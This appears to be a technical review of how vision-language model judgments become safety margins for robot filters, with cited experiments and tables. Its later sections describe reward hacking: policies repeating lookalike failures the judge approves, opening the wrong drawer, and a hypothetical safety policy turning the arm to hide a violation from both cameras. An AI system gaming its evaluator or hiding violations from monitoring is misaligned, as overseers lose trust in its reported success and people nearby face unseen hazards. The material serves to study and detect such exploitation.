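A safety filter needs a margin for every state, but a VLM gives its verdict in words. A developer can replace each verdict with a constant, train a classifier on the verdicts, or have the VLM score several aspects of the image and calibrate the total. The VLM can also identify the hazard while other software measures the distance to it. This last method relies least on the VLM but covers the narrowest range of failures.

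### A constant for each verdict

The simplest margin, which Tabbara and colleagues describe, is a constant for each verdict, for example −1 for "failure" and +1 for "not failure".

Learned filters usually solve a discounted version of the safety equation, in which later failures count for less:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, s′ is the state that follows, a′ is the next action, and γ is a number slightly below 1. If an unavoidable failure is k steps away, the value is 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, this is −0.81 ten steps before the failure, but it is above zero at 69 steps, or about 3.5 seconds at 20 steps per second. The filter would therefore accept some states where failure is unavoidable but far enough away.

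This point depends on the constants. With −5 for a failure instead of −1, the value is 1 − 6γᵏ, which stays negative up to 178 steps before the failure. The VLM's verdicts don't help the developer choose between −1 and −5.

The discount gives graded values only to states from which the robot can no longer avoid failure, so every other state gets a value of +1.

### What a filter achieved with exact distances

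Tabbara and colleagues considered VLM labels too unreliable for their filter, so they took its margin from the simulator. For collision rules, the margin is the smallest distance between a forbidden object and any part of the arm or the object it holds, minus a required clearance.

Their filter is language-conditioned, meaning it takes the rule as an input. The vision-language part of the policy π0.5 turns two camera views, readings of the arm's position and a rule such as "avoid the wine bottle" into 968 lists of 2,048 numbers each. The filter averages these into a single list and uses it to estimate Q for the proposed action. The same scene can therefore get different values under different rules. If the value is too low, the filter samples other actions and picks the acceptable one closest to the original.

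The researchers tested the filter on 50 scenes per task. The robot moves a block to a goal in Safe Grab and wipes dirt off a table in Safe Wipe, with one or two forbidden objects nearby in both tasks. In the stacking tasks, the rule specifies which block to grasp next, but the unfiltered controller always goes for the nearest one.

| Task and measure | No filter | Filter using camera images | Filter using exact object positions |
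|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Grab, attempts with a collision | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Safe Grab, attempts completed | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| Safe Wipe, attempts with a collision | 84% | 72% | 48% |
| Safe Wipe, share of dirt wiped | 62% | 6.4% | 8.6% |
| Three blocks, grasped in the right order | 0% | 80% | 82% |
| Three blocks, stack completed | 0% | 52% | 48% |
| Four blocks, grasped in the right order | 0% | 64% | 94% |
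| Four blocks, stack completed | 0% | 0% | 14% |

The filter reduced collisions, but in Safe Grab the robot still hit a forbidden object in 46% of attempts, even when the filter had every object's exact position and an exact margin. Neither poor vision nor a poor judge can therefore explain those collisions. When two forbidden objects stood close together, the filter sometimes steered the arm away from one and into the other. The controller also follows a fixed plan, so the arm often jittered in front of an obstacle and never finished the task. With 50 scenes, sampling error could move these percentages by up to 14 points either way.

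The filter responds to the rule. In Safe Grab scenes with one forbidden and one permitted object, the controller steered the arm toward each in turn. The arm hit the forbidden object in 26% of attempts and the permitted one in 74%. With objects that were not in the training scenes, the figures were 52% and 60%, so the filter hardly distinguished forbidden objects from permitted ones.

These results show how well a language-conditioned filter can perform with a correct margin. Tabbara and colleagues never trained a filter on VLM labels, so their experiments can't show how much worse such a filter would perform.

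### A classifier on a learned latent state

A latent safety filter works on a world model's latent state, the list of numbers the model compresses camera images into. In the original version, Nakamura and colleagues labeled images as safe or failed and trained a small network to compute the margin from the latent state. Their labels came from people and simulators, but a VLM could supply them instead.

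The training penalty is max(0, δ − l) for a safe image and max(0, δ + l) for a failed one, where l is the margin and δ is a positive constant. With δ = 0.5, a safe image with a margin of 0.2 adds a penalty of 0.3, and one with a margin of 0.5 or more adds none. The penalty does not make the margin larger when the bottle is farther away, so the network tends to learn a steep step at the edge of the failure set.

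A steep step makes filtering abrupt. In their later work on smooth filtering, Nakamura and colleagues choose the action closest to the policy's that satisfies this condition, apart from a small allowance for learning errors:

Q(z, a) ≥ α × Q(z, safest action)

Here z is the latent state. With α = 0.9, an action may use up at most a tenth of the remaining safety value. If the value falls gradually, the robot slows gradually as it approaches the boundary. If the value stays near its maximum until just before the boundary, the filter allows almost every action until it is nearly too late, then blocks almost all of them.

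Nakamura and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the robot's dynamics and the discount, the value function's steepness is at most a fixed multiple of the margin's. Under those conditions, a smooth margin is enough for a smooth value function. The evidence that a steep margin causes trouble comes from their experiments, since the theorem doesn't show that it always does.

They smooth the margin without extra labels. During training, they pick points on straight lines between safe and failed latent states and penalise the network where the margin's slope differs from a chosen value. With a simulated car, this cut the average largest jump in the margin between consecutive steps from 1.2 to 0.17, without making it worse at identifying failures. They then tested each filter on a real robot arm in 60 attempts to lift an open bag of sweets.

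| Filter | Spilled | No spill, but not lifted | Lifted without a spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switches to the safest action at the last moment | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Adjusts actions, ordinary classifier margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Adjusts actions, smoothed margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The ordinary classifier margin prevented every spill, but its steepness left tasks unfinished. Smoothing doesn't correct wrong labels or turn the margin into a physical distance. The slope describes how the margin changes with distance between latent states, so a margin of 0.4 doesn't mean that the gripper is 4 cm from anything.

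### When safe and unsafe states share a latent state

A classifier can use only the information that the latent state contains. World-model training rewards good prediction, and a model can sometimes predict well without encoding a small obstacle. If a safe and an unsafe scene have the same latent state, the classifier gives them the same margin, however accurate the labeller is.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* with a ball that has to roll through a simulated maze containing a block. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in where the block stands, so the same action is safe in one and dangerous in the other. A filter can tell the two scenes apart only if its latent state records the block's position.

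They also measure the overlap of a latent by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If 450 of 1,000 safe actions are in such cells, the overlap is 0.45, and a filter that makes one decision per cell would have to refuse at least 45% of the safe actions to refuse every unsafe one.

The table compares latent states from three encoders, the networks that compress the images. The researchers set each filter to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

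| Latent state | Overlap | Scene pairs separated | Safe actions refused | Block collisions accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model without safety labels | 0.96–0.97 | 0% | 30% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model trained partly on safety labels | 0.94–0.96 | 10% | 32% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 0.44–0.46 | 86% | 16% | 2.9% | 72% |

The plain world model's filter met the 2% target overall but accepted 15.3% of the actions that would hit the block. A developer who checked only the overall miss rate wouldn't notice this problem. The block was visible in the camera images but missing from the latent state.

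With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as with no filter, but 6% of its attempts ended in contact with a wall, more than with the other two filters. Mootz and colleagues tested only one maze and one world model. The overlap also depends on cell size, and with half as many groups of latent states, the separate encoder's overlap was 0.52 to 0.54.

The labels came from the simulator. If they came from a VLM instead, a separate encoder would learn to keep whatever information predicts the VLM's judgments, even when those judgments are wrong.

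The averaging step in the language-conditioned filter may also discard useful information. When Tabbara and colleagues replaced the plain average with a learned weighting, contact with permitted objects in Safe Grab rose from 74% to 84%, and collisions with forbidden ones stayed at 26%. In Safe Wipe, however, collisions rose from 38% to 64%. The learned weighting also uses 968 times as much memory for each stored step.

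### Scoring a rubric

A VLM can supply graded values directly if the prompt asks for scores instead of a verdict. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) uses Qwen3-VL-8B to score each camera frame on five separate questions, from 0 for no danger to 1 for the greatest danger. The prompt describes what the levels look like. For contact, 0.0 means clear separation, 0.3 means an obstacle is within about one robot's width, and 1.0 means the obstacle dominates the frame.

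The table shows the rubric for TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, with invented scores for one frame.

| Rubric | Question | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | How close is the nearest obstacle? | 5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Heading | Is the robot moving towards it? | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Contact | Is the robot touching it, or about to? | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Occlusion | Could part of an obstacle be hidden? | 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
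| Clearance | How little room is left to get around it? | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The weighted sum, called ρ, is 7.8 for this frame and can be at most 19. It doesn't yet have a boundary between safe and failed, so Tayal and Nambi calibrate it by Platt scaling, with a slope a and an offset b:

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aρ + b)))

l = −(aρ + b)

The margin l is zero where the fitted probability is one half. Suppose the fit gives a = 0.5 and b = −4, which puts this boundary at ρ = 8. The frame then has aρ + b = 3.9 − 4 = −0.1, so its margin is +0.1 and its probability of being unsafe is 0.475. If the robot turned straight towards the obstacle and the heading score rose to 1.0, ρ would be 9.4, the margin −0.7 and the probability 0.67.

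Separate questions make it easier for a developer to see which score was wrong. The occlusion question can also lower the margin when the view is poor, though it contributes at most 2 of the 19 points.

Some of the questions concern the future. A robot heading for an obstacle gets a lower margin even if it has plenty of room to brake, and the contact score is already at its maximum when the robot is "about to be" in contact. The safety value function is supposed to compute future safety from a margin that describes the present. If the margin already includes the future, the filter counts the danger twice and may avoid states from which the robot could easily recover.

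### Where the zero point falls

Tayal and Nambi fit a and b using one label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened. They copy this label to every frame, so in an episode that ends in a collision, the uneventful frames at the start also count as unsafe. The fit gives equal total weight to the frames labelled safe and those labelled unsafe.

A small example shows what this does to the zero point. Suppose there are only two kinds of frame, open floor with ρ = 2 and a close obstacle with ρ = 10. Close frames make up 5% of the safe episodes and 20% of the unsafe ones. The fitted margins are then

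open floor: ln(0.95 / 0.80) = +0.17

close obstacle: ln(0.05 / 0.20) = −1.39

On the line through these two points, the margin reaches zero at ρ = 2.9. Every close pass therefore gets a negative margin, even in episodes where nothing went wrong. Any frame that scores slightly higher than open floor also gets a negative margin.

The margin is zero when a frame is equally typical of safe and unsafe episodes, not when contact begins. This zero point also depends on the policy that produced the episodes. If cautious driving made close frames rarer in the safe episodes, the same close pass would get an even lower margin.

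This boundary also depends on the episode labels, which come from outside the VLM. A simulator can detect contact reliably, but on a real robot a person, a sensor or another judge has to supply the labels, and their errors also move the zero point. A developer could reduce the problem by labelling a few hundred individual frames close to the boundary and refitting only b.

### What the rubric margin achieved

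ShieldVLA uses the margin to train a policy and does not run a filter afterwards. During training, it learns Q from the margins. Where Q is above a threshold, training improves the policy's task performance, and elsewhere it makes the policy safer. The results therefore don't show how well the same margin would work in a run-time filter.

Tayal and Nambi compared the rubric margin with a simple collision signal from the simulator, which is +1 when the robot is safe and −5 when it collides. Success means reaching the goal without any violation. The safety cost is averaged over episodes and measured differently in each environment. For TurtleBot, it is the number of 0.1-second steps the robot spends inside the obstacle, which the simulator lets it drive through.

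| Simulated task | Success, collision signal | Success, rubric | Safety cost, collision signal | Safety cost, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot navigation | 0.31 | 0.54 | 2.80 | 6.90 |
| Household navigation | 0.65 | 0.68 | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| Household fetching | 0.60 | 0.49 | 7.14 | 5.50 |
| Robot arm reaching past a cylinder | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.20 | 3.50 |

The rubric raises both success and safety cost for TurtleBot and the arm, and lowers both for household fetching. It improves both measures only in household navigation, where the gains are no larger than the variation between training runs. TurtleBot succeeds more often with the rubric, but some of its violations are long. At least 54% of its episodes with the rubric had no violation, so the others averaged at least 15 steps inside the obstacle.

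Tayal and Nambi argue that success is lower because the collision signal gives no information away from the boundary, so training turns to safety too early. The penalty of −5 probably also contributes. With their TurtleBot settings, γ = 0.95 and a threshold of 0.1, this signal puts Q below the threshold up to 3.6 seconds before a collision the current policy is heading for. With a penalty of −1, it would be up to 1.5 seconds. The comparison therefore varies both how the signal is graded and how large its penalty is. It also doesn't include yes-or-no verdicts from a VLM, so it can't show whether rubric scores work better than such verdicts.

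In a simpler test, a simulated car steers around circular obstacles seen from above, and the simulator can provide the exact distance to them. Using that distance as the margin gave a success rate of 0.38 and a safety cost of 1.13, compared with 0.32 and 1.30 for the rubric. The difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. Lowering the threshold on Q from 0.20 to 0.05 gave the rubric version a success rate of 0.46 and a safety cost of 0.82, so the threshold may matter at least as much as the source of the margin. Distance is much easier to judge from above than from a camera on the robot.

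The individual scores are weak. For TurtleBot, the researchers selected 160 robot positions and measured how well ρ ranked unsafe cases above safe ones near the boundary, before contact. The AUROC with the five questions was 0.512, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A larger VLM then generated two more questions from pairs of frames that the scores had ranked wrongly, about the obstacle's edge and its overlap with the robot. Adding these questions raised the AUROC to 0.608.

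In household navigation, the AUROC was 0.548, but this may understate the scorer's performance because only whole episodes were labeled. If a tenth of the frames in each unsafe episode were dangerous, a scorer that identified exactly those frames would reach only 0.55, since it would score the other frames the same as frames in safe episodes. The low AUROC could be due to a poor scorer, overly coarse labels, or both.

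The smaller Qwen3-VL-2B had an AUROC of 0.500 on the TurtleBot test because it gave all five questions the same score. Yet the policy trained with it reached a success rate of 0.56 and a cost of 7.59, compared with 0.54 and 6.90 for the 8B model. The 8B model had a clearer advantage only after the researchers changed the colours or lighting. Perhaps the training only needed scores that separate open floor from nearby obstacles, which this AUROC doesn't measure. In any case, the improvement in the policy is not good evidence that the VLM can locate the edge of the failure set.

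### Measuring the distance to a named hazard

If the VLM only has to find an object, the rest of the system can compute the margin with ordinary geometry. Santos and colleagues do this with the boxes that OWLv2 draws around named hazards. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) extends this idea to more kinds of rules for mobile robots.

A language model first converts the user's instruction into a short form that lists the type of rule, the object, a minimum distance and speed limits. It produced a correct form in 52 of 60 trials and a request for clarification in the other eight. Two image models then outline the object, and a depth camera gives its position. For a rule to keep away from something, the margin is the distance to the object minus the minimum distance. For a speed rule, the margin is the speed limit minus the current speed.

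A rule such as "be extra careful near stairs" allows the robot to be either far away or slow. In simplified form, with a distance of 1 m and a limit of 0.3 m/s, the margin is

l = max(distance − 1.0, 0.3 − speed).

When the robot is 0.8 m from the stairs and moving at 0.2 m/s, the margin is max(−0.2, +0.1) = +0.1, so the robot is following the rule. At the same distance and 0.5 m/s, both terms are −0.2, so it is breaking the rule. If several rules apply, the filter uses the smallest margin.

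The table shows the results in simulation, where the robot knew its own position and had perfect depth measurements.

| Kind of rule | Attempts | Kept the rule | Kept the rule and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't go beneath an object | 25 | 100% | 92% |
| Keep a set distance | 10 | 100% | 80% |
| Slow down near an object | 30 | 93% | 90% |
| Several rules together | 15 | 93% | 73% |
| General warnings, such as care near stairs | 10 | 100% | 60% |

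Many of the failures were timeouts, where the system had blocked too much space or the filter kept overriding the robot. An accurate outline helps avoid these timeouts. Feng and colleagues also tested their own filter with the boxes from the earlier system. For rules about areas to avoid, 45% of attempts timed out because the boxes covered too much space, compared with 5% with the outlines.

Depth measurements can also help with hidden contact by showing whether the arm is in front of the bottle. But both systems are for robots that drive, and Feng and colleagues leave manipulation to future work. They list missed objects and errors in the robot's position estimate among the remaining problems.

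Geometry can express a failure only if positions, angles or speeds define it and the robot can measure them. A toppled bottle qualifies if the robot tracks the bottle's tilt, and a displaced carton qualifies if the robot recorded where the carton started. A formula for a cup that is about to spill is much harder to write, because spilling depends on the water's motion as well as the cup's angle. Excessive force and unstable stacks are also hard to express as distances. After a spill, a detector may be able to outline the puddle so that a mobile robot can avoid it, but that is too late to stop the arm from spilling the water.

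### Checking the margins against the filter's needs

The filter needs a margin that has the right sign, takes similar values for similar frames, is graded near the boundary and is computed within the control step.

| Margin | Sign | Similar frames | Graded near the boundary | Speed during operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | As accurate as the VLM's verdicts | Jumps when the verdict changes | No | Too slow if it needs a VLM call at every step |
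| Classifier | Limited by both the labels and the latent state | Steadier if training limits the slope | Only if training limits the slope | Fast enough with a small network |
| Rubric | Depends on where calibration puts zero | Not yet measured | Yes, but the evidence near the boundary is weak | Fast only if a small network learns it in advance |
| Geometric | Good for objects the detector finds and the rule can describe | Depends on detection and tracking | Yes, in measured units | Fast for distances, slower for new objects |

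Getting the margin's sign right is the most important requirement, because smoothing a classifier or adding rubric levels can't reveal a failure that the VLM never detects. The value function can carry a sign error in one frame back to the states that lead there. During training, a policy may also learn to exploit states that the judge wrongly labels as safe.

A filter can be too slow even with the VLM out of the control loop. Tabbara and colleagues' language-conditioned filter takes 43 milliseconds per step if it switches directly to a safe action, just within their limit of 50. The version in their results table, which searches for a safe action close to the original, takes about 220 milliseconds, and the simulator paused while it ran. Nakamura and colleagues' bag-lifting filter checks 7,600 possible actions in about 10 milliseconds. In one test by Santos and colleagues, updating the filter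 for a new instruction took 3 seconds, and when an instruction came too late, the robot could not stay completely out of the area it had been told to avoid.

For the cup scene, the developer could compute margins for the distance to the bottle and the tilt of the cup from geometry, and use a classifier for spilled water. If the filter took the smallest margin, either method could trigger a failure, but the filter would also have the false alarms of both. The developer would first have to put the margins on a common scale, since 0.05 might mean 5 cm for the distance margin and almost complete uncertainty for the classifier's.

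A simple test can find many problems before anyone trains a filter. The tester places the gripper at measured distances from the bottle, for example 20, 10, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0 cm, and computes the margin at each. If the required clearance is 2 cm, the margin should fall steadily and cross zero near 2 cm. The tester then repeats this with different lighting, bottle positions and arm poses, including some that hide the point of contact. If the margin always crosses zero at about 6 cm, changing the offset can correct it. If it crosses at 6 cm in one pose but stays positive at contact in another, no single offset will work, and the robot needs a better judge, another camera or a touch sensor.

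## What happens when a policy is trained against the judge

The tests described so far use recordings or robot positions that nobody chose to get a favorable verdict. But a policy trained on the judge's verdicts tries many actions and repeats the ones the judge labels as successes, including failures it has mislabeled. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns high scores this way without doing the task.

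### How training concentrates the errors

Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts to put the cup on the tray, and 200 succeed. In 50 others, the cup stands behind the tray but appears on camera to be on it. The remaining 750 are obvious failures. The judge approves 90% of the successes, 90% of the lookalikes and 2% of the obvious failures. It therefore rejects 740 of the 800 failures, which gives it a failure recall of 0.925 and a balanced accuracy of 0.91.

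The judge approves 240 attempts, of which 180 are successes, 45 are lookalikes and 15 are obvious failures. If one round of training makes the policy repeat its approved attempts in the same proportions, 75% of the new attempts (180/240) succeed. The table continues the calculation for a second round.

| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 20% | 75% | 80% |
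| Lookalike failures | 5% | 19% | 20% |
| Obvious failures | 75% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Attempts the judge approves | 24% | 85% | 90% |
| Judge's failure recall | 0.925 | 0.32 | 0.11 |

The judge doesn't change during training, but its failure recall falls sharply because almost all the remaining failures look like successes. Someone tracking only the success rate would see a large improvement.

Further rounds would keep the ratio at four successes for every lookalike, since the judge approves both equally often. If it approved every lookalike but still only 90% of the successes, the lookalikes would outnumber the successes after 14 rounds. A real policy can also find ways to fool the judge that were not among its original attempts.

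### When a general-purpose VLM supplies the reward

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 40 tasks, such as opening drawers and picking up cans, in four simulators and on a real robot. Each policy started with random movements, and its only reward was a VLM's running estimate of progress. Policies trained with SOLE-R1, a VLM built for this purpose, succeeded at least half the time on 24 tasks, compared with 7 tasks for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini.

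The researchers compared perceived success, the highest progress score the judge gave, with true success, the highest reward based on the task's actual state. When training with GPT-5 or Gemini as the judge failed, perceived success was often high while true success stayed near zero. When training with SOLE-R1 failed, both measures were more often low, which means that its scores correctly reflected the failure but gave the policy too little guidance to improve.

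They also reviewed failed attempts by hand and assigned each a main cause.

| Main cause | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Object's state was unclear from the views | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Judge relied on signs such as closeness to the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Judge reported a success that the pictures contradicted | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |

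The general-purpose models sometimes mistook a hidden object for a lifted one, or a gripper near an object for one grasping it. Judges make similar mistakes on recorded attempts, but here the policies learned to produce the misleading views. Gumbsch and colleagues saw the same pattern in their nut task, where the judge's rewards rose even though the policy never succeeded.

Training a judge on realistic failed attempts can make it harder to exploit. When Schroeder and colleagues removed these attempts from SOLE-R1's training data, leaving only expert attempts and reversed clips of them, reward hacking increased substantially. They still warn that policies can exploit SOLE-R1's errors in unfamiliar conditions, and that SOLE-R1 can't replace a robot's safety mechanisms.

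### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) present evidence in *RoboReward* that a judge's accuracy on recordings is a useful guide to how well it works in training. They tested 22 VLMs on 2,831 examples of real robots, asking each model to score the final progress from 1 to 5. The average error was 0.665 points for their specialist model, RoboReward-8B, 0.691 for GPT-5 mini, 0.811 for GPT-5 and 0.851 for Gemini 3 Pro. They then used two of the models to train a real robot arm.

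| Source of reward | Benchmark error | Success at moving a toy monkey | Success at opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| Human | – | 75% | 90% |

Each success rate comes from only 20 trials, but the more accurate judge produced the better policy on both tasks. In simulation, the judge's accuracy correlated with the trained policy's performance at 0.83. That comparison used several versions of one model on three tasks. It measured only overall performance, so it could have missed an increase in a particular kind of failure.

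Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this in *CriticHack*. They trained a policy to open the middle drawer of several and counted how often it opened the upper drawer further instead. The judges were RoboReward-8B and RoboMeter, the VLM whose response time is given earlier. As a control, they trained the same policy on the simulator's measure of task completion.

| Source of reward | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
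|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| RoboMeter | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

RoboMeter had looked accurate before training. Its AUROC for ranking successes above failures was 0.850, but for successes against wrong-drawer failures it was only 0.539, barely better than guessing. Wrong-drawer failures made up about 17% of all failures, and RoboMeter ranked successes above the rest about 91% of the time, so the overall figure is

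0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

The easy failures hid the weakness. Luo and colleagues explain the effect of training with a standard formula for methods that penalise a policy for drifting from its original behaviour:

new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

A smaller β means stronger training. Under weak training, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all the attempts it can replace. RoboMeter gave wrong-drawer failures an average of 0.61, against 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts. Training therefore made both wrong-drawer failures and successes more common. The formula doesn't cover new behaviour that the policy learns during training, so its predictions are approximate.

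### Missed failures and false alarms during training

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an early study of the two kinds of error, found that rewarding a failure does more damage than withholding a reward from a success. The experiments used video games and older models that score how well pictures match text. In one experiment, the researchers removed a percentage of the correct rewards. In another, they kept all the correct rewards and added small false ones over the same percentage of the map. The false rewards reduced the final score more.

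The comparison isn't quite even, because a given percentage of the map usually contains far more places than the same percentage of the rewarded places. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks, in which true rewards are very rare, may exaggerate the harm from false ones. Withholding rewards can also hurt training, as SOLE-R1's failures show. A policy can't learn anything from a judge that never approves anything, even though it can't exploit that judge.

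### Whether a safety policy would exploit its labels

The safety policy inside a filter chooses the action with the highest learned safety value, so it could also exploit a wrong label. In the braking example, a gripper 7 cm from the bottle and moving at 4 cm per step can no longer keep the required clearance. Suppose the judge labels violations as safe whenever the arm hides the bottle from both cameras. If the gripper can turn so that the arm blocks both views, that path gets a positive value, so the safety policy will choose it over braking in full view, and the filter may not intervene.

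With labels of only +1 and −1, a violation hidden from the judge scores no higher than a truly safe state. The policy therefore gains most from a wrong label when the robot has run out of safe options. A graded margin could make the problem worse, because the judge might score some violations higher than ordinary safe states, which would reward the policy for committing them even when it could easily avoid them.

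The worst-case objective makes scattered judge errors hard to exploit, because a safety policy's value depends on the lowest margin along the whole path. A task policy, by contrast, can gain from a single false approval. Persistent errors and brief contacts that the judge misses are easier for a safety policy to exploit.

When the VLM labels data offline, the policy can't query it in new situations, but it can exploit the small network trained on those labels, including in states unlike any in the training data. Fixed labels are easier to audit, but nothing corrects them when the policy reaches new states. Because the filter leaves most actions to the task policy, the safety policy has fewer chances to exploit errors, but it takes over near the boundary, where a wrong label is most dangerous.

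No published experiment appears to have trained a safety policy on a VLM's failure labels and then checked those labels in the states the policy visited. ShieldVLA trains a policy on VLM-based margins, but its success rates and safety costs don't show whether the policy exploited the VLM's judgments or the boundary was badly placed.

The evidence about errors in world models is better. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car whose world model had no training examples of the car entering one of two forbidden areas. The model predicted that a car driving into that area would jump to a safe place. A safety value learned from such predictions rates a dangerous action as a way to reach safety.

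*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested safety filters that relied on inaccurate world models. In one test, a simulated arm had to carry a globe past a vase, and the original latent filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover. In another, a car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as its world model expected. One adaptive filter checks for model errors by comparing its safety value with the target used to train it. Both came from the same wrong model, so they matched, and the car crashed because the filter missed the error.

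Cao and Bansal's own filter instead compares each prediction with the next observation, and assumes a worse outcome when recent predictions have been wrong. On a real arm working from delayed images, it prevented about twice as many failures as the next best filter. But the errors in these experiments did not come from the failure labels, and the results show overconfidence and late intervention, not a policy exploiting wrong labels. The filter also wouldn't detect a wrong label, because a world model can predict a hidden contact perfectly while the judge labels it safe.

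The closest experiments on training with visual safety scores use CLIP, an older model that measures how well a picture matches a caption. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, used it to adjust the training of simulated cars while keeping the simulator's true collision cost. The share of episodes with very high collision costs fell from 31.6% to 19.4% in the hardest setting but rose from 14.0% to 32.7% in the easiest. In a separate racing environment, they found no evidence that the scores predicted collisions.

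A follow-up, *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), replaced the confidence computed from each picture with a constant. The share of such episodes differed by only 1.6 percentage points, well within chance. A safer policy therefore doesn't prove that the judge recognises danger. The true collision cost still limited the policy, so these experiments also can't show what happens when the judge alone defines failure.

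### Checking for exploitation

Luo and colleagues propose a check to run before training. The tester runs the original policy, sorts its attempts by true outcome and compares the judge's average score for each kind of failure with its average score for the attempts that failure could replace. A higher score for the failure predicts that training will make it more common. The check was right in all nine of their studies, and seven of the predictions were made before training. It took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

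The corresponding check for a safety judge is its failure recall on each kind of violation, because a policy could exploit any kind the judge usually misses.

During training, the tester should regularly collect new attempts from the current policy and have people or sensors label them without seeing the judge's verdicts. The simplest measure is

gap = share judged safe − share truly safe.

Suppose that early in training the judge passes 92% of attempts as safe and people pass 90%. Later the judge passes 98% and people pass only 84%. The gap has grown from 2 to 14 percentage points, but the policy would seem to be improving if only the judge's pass rate were tracked. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of VLMs that answer questions about pictures, includes a similar measure called the reward-oracle gap.

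A small gap can still hide errors, because missed failures and false alarms cancel each other out. The tester should therefore also track recall on both failures and successes in the new attempts, along with task progress. In the hardest driving setting, 28.6% of episodes with CLIP-based training had no collision cost but very low reward, compared with 5.2% without it, so some of the apparent safety may have come from cars that did little.

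The filter seldom intervenes, so ordinary attempts may contain few states that the safety policy steered the robot into. The tester should also start the robot close to the boundary, let the safety policy act alone and label where the robot ends up. In simulation or with soft replacement objects, the tester can include starts from which failure is unavoidable, to see whether the policy steers towards failures that the judge can't detect.

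If the checks show that the policy is exploiting an error, the developer can add the new labels to the training data and retrain the margin, but the next check needs new attempts because the policy may find another weakness. Fixes designed for task rewards may not suit a safety judge. Luo and colleagues stopped the increase in wrong-drawer failures by returning every object not named in the instruction to its original position before showing the judge the simulated pictures. If the instruction mentions only the cup and the tray, the same fix would stand a toppled wine bottle upright and hide the safety violation from the judge.
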